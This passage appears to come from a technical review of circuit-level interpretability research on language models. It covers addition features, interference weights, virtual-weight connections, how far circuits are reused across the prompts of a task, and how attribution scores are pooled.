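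The model needs an intermediate step because the input to a feature is additive in the two numbers. It is a part p that depends on the first number plus a part q that depends on the second, so

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must too. A feature active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it could not detect sums of 5 in one step.

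Interventions mostly supported the graph. Reversing the sign of the features for 6 changed the answer to 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Doing the same to the features for 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

The researchers then took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Features for sums ending in 5, for example, receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. The graph for 36 + 59 could show only the first of these connections, so the fixed weights gave a more general account of how the model adds.

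Addition is an unusually favourable case because the researchers could test every possible input and plot exactly when each feature was active. Before making these plots, they had judged one feature from examples of text and wrongly concluded that it represented sums ending in 5, when it was a lookup feature for 6 + 9. For most other behaviour, they found the fixed connections difficult to understand, partly because virtual weights leave out everything that travels through attention.

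### How far can filtering go?

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures interference in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million virtual weights when it is written out as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the outputs makes "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

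They estimated how much each weight changes the output probabilities on average. For a sample of weights, they also measured how much the prediction loss rises when the weight is removed. The weights with the largest effects on the output were overwhelmingly helpful, while those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3.

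That still leaves about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading circuits that hold on every input. They suspect that further progress requires a better choice of features rather than a better filter. Their measures also depend on the data, since the connection from "IN" to "utions" would be useful in a text where "utions" followed "IN".

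In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared a model's fixed connections, called virtual weights, with the graphs for individual prompts. Many strong virtual weights matched connections in the graphs for relevant prompts, but some did not hold across contexts. They therefore used the weights only to suggest which tokens activate a feature, then ran the model on each token to check. For features that depend on context, they clustered the inputs according to which earlier features and heads contributed, and described each cluster separately. This is a regional account, similar to grouping cases by the features they depend on.

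Fixed connections can also help predict what will happen on one prompt. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two features that both seemed to represent green were active when a model gave the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's TWERA connections led mainly to features for colour codes in software. When the researchers asked the model for the colour code for green, suppressing that feature made it give the code for blue.

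They then tested whether a language model could identify which of three to five similar features would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only examples of text that activated each feature, and 0.381 when also given each feature's TWERA connections. The improvement is modest, and the test had only ten groups of features.

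### Do prompts of the same task share a circuit?

Importance can also be measured across the prompts of one task, such as addition, rather than on one prompt or across all prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the same components matter across the prompts of a task, and whether they matter only for that task. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task from the previous section, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

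For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores as the prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when the researchers switch off its own circuit, minus the average loss when they switch off another task's circuit. The table compares two attribution methods: integrated gradients along a path shared by all components, and the relevance method RelP.

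| Measure and method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. The first result is partly due to the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components. A circuit contains 24 components, and with integrated gradients, 20 to 24 of them are MLP blocks on average. The circuits for any two prompts therefore have to be similar, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

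Li and Subramani chose neurons for the finer analysis partly because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a circuit as sparsely as learned features do. Li and Subramani also repeated the analysis with learned features of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17% for these features and 9% for neurons, and the specificity gaps were nearly equal.

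On the names task, switching off the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. Switching off the top tenth of features for each prompt made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, but the second intervention also switched off many more features, roughly 1,000 to 3,000 per prompt.

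### Different mechanisms or noisy scores?

Low reuse can mean the model uses different mechanisms in different contexts. Suppose a task's prompts fall into three equally common kinds, each with its own neurons. Each neuron then appears in only a third of the circuits, below the half needed to count as reused, so reuse is 0%. But reuse would also be 0% if the same neurons mattered on every prompt and scoring errors put each of them in the top tenth on only a third of the prompts.

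Li and Subramani's results show that the scores are unreliable. On the same prompt, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit). With integrated gradients alone, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. However, a method that made the same mistake on every prompt would still give consistent circuits, so the disagreement between methods doesn't show that noise causes the low reuse.

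*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence for different mechanisms. The study divided tasks into variants, for example by sentence structure, and found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts. Using that many prompts averages out much of the noise in individual scores. A circuit from one variant often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. In all three models tested, the names task had pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant.

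Little overlap between two circuits is weaker evidence of a change in how the model works than such a failure is. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that several circuits with few connections in common can reproduce the same behaviour. An attribution method might therefore select a different circuit on each prompt even if the model works the same way on all of them.

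Very narrow features would also lower reuse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Li and Subramani tested this explanation by using four times as many learned features on three tasks. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on the third, addition, so narrow features probably explain only a small part of the result.

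These explanations can all be partly true. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each concept. The graphs shared a core of features but differed outside it. The most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, though that ratio does not show that they appear on most prompts. To separate noise from real differences, researchers could switch off the same sample of neurons one at a time on many prompts and compare the measured effects. If the important neurons still varied across prompts, errors in attribution could not be the reason.

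Researchers who pool scores across prompts also have to decide what kind of importance they want. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps one fact fixed, varies the wording over m prompts, and combines a feature's scores Φ as

(Σ Φ^ρ / m)^(1/ρ)

Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four wordings, and another scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With ρ = 1/2, the combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the feature that recurs ranks higher. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, so the feature with a single high score ranks higher.
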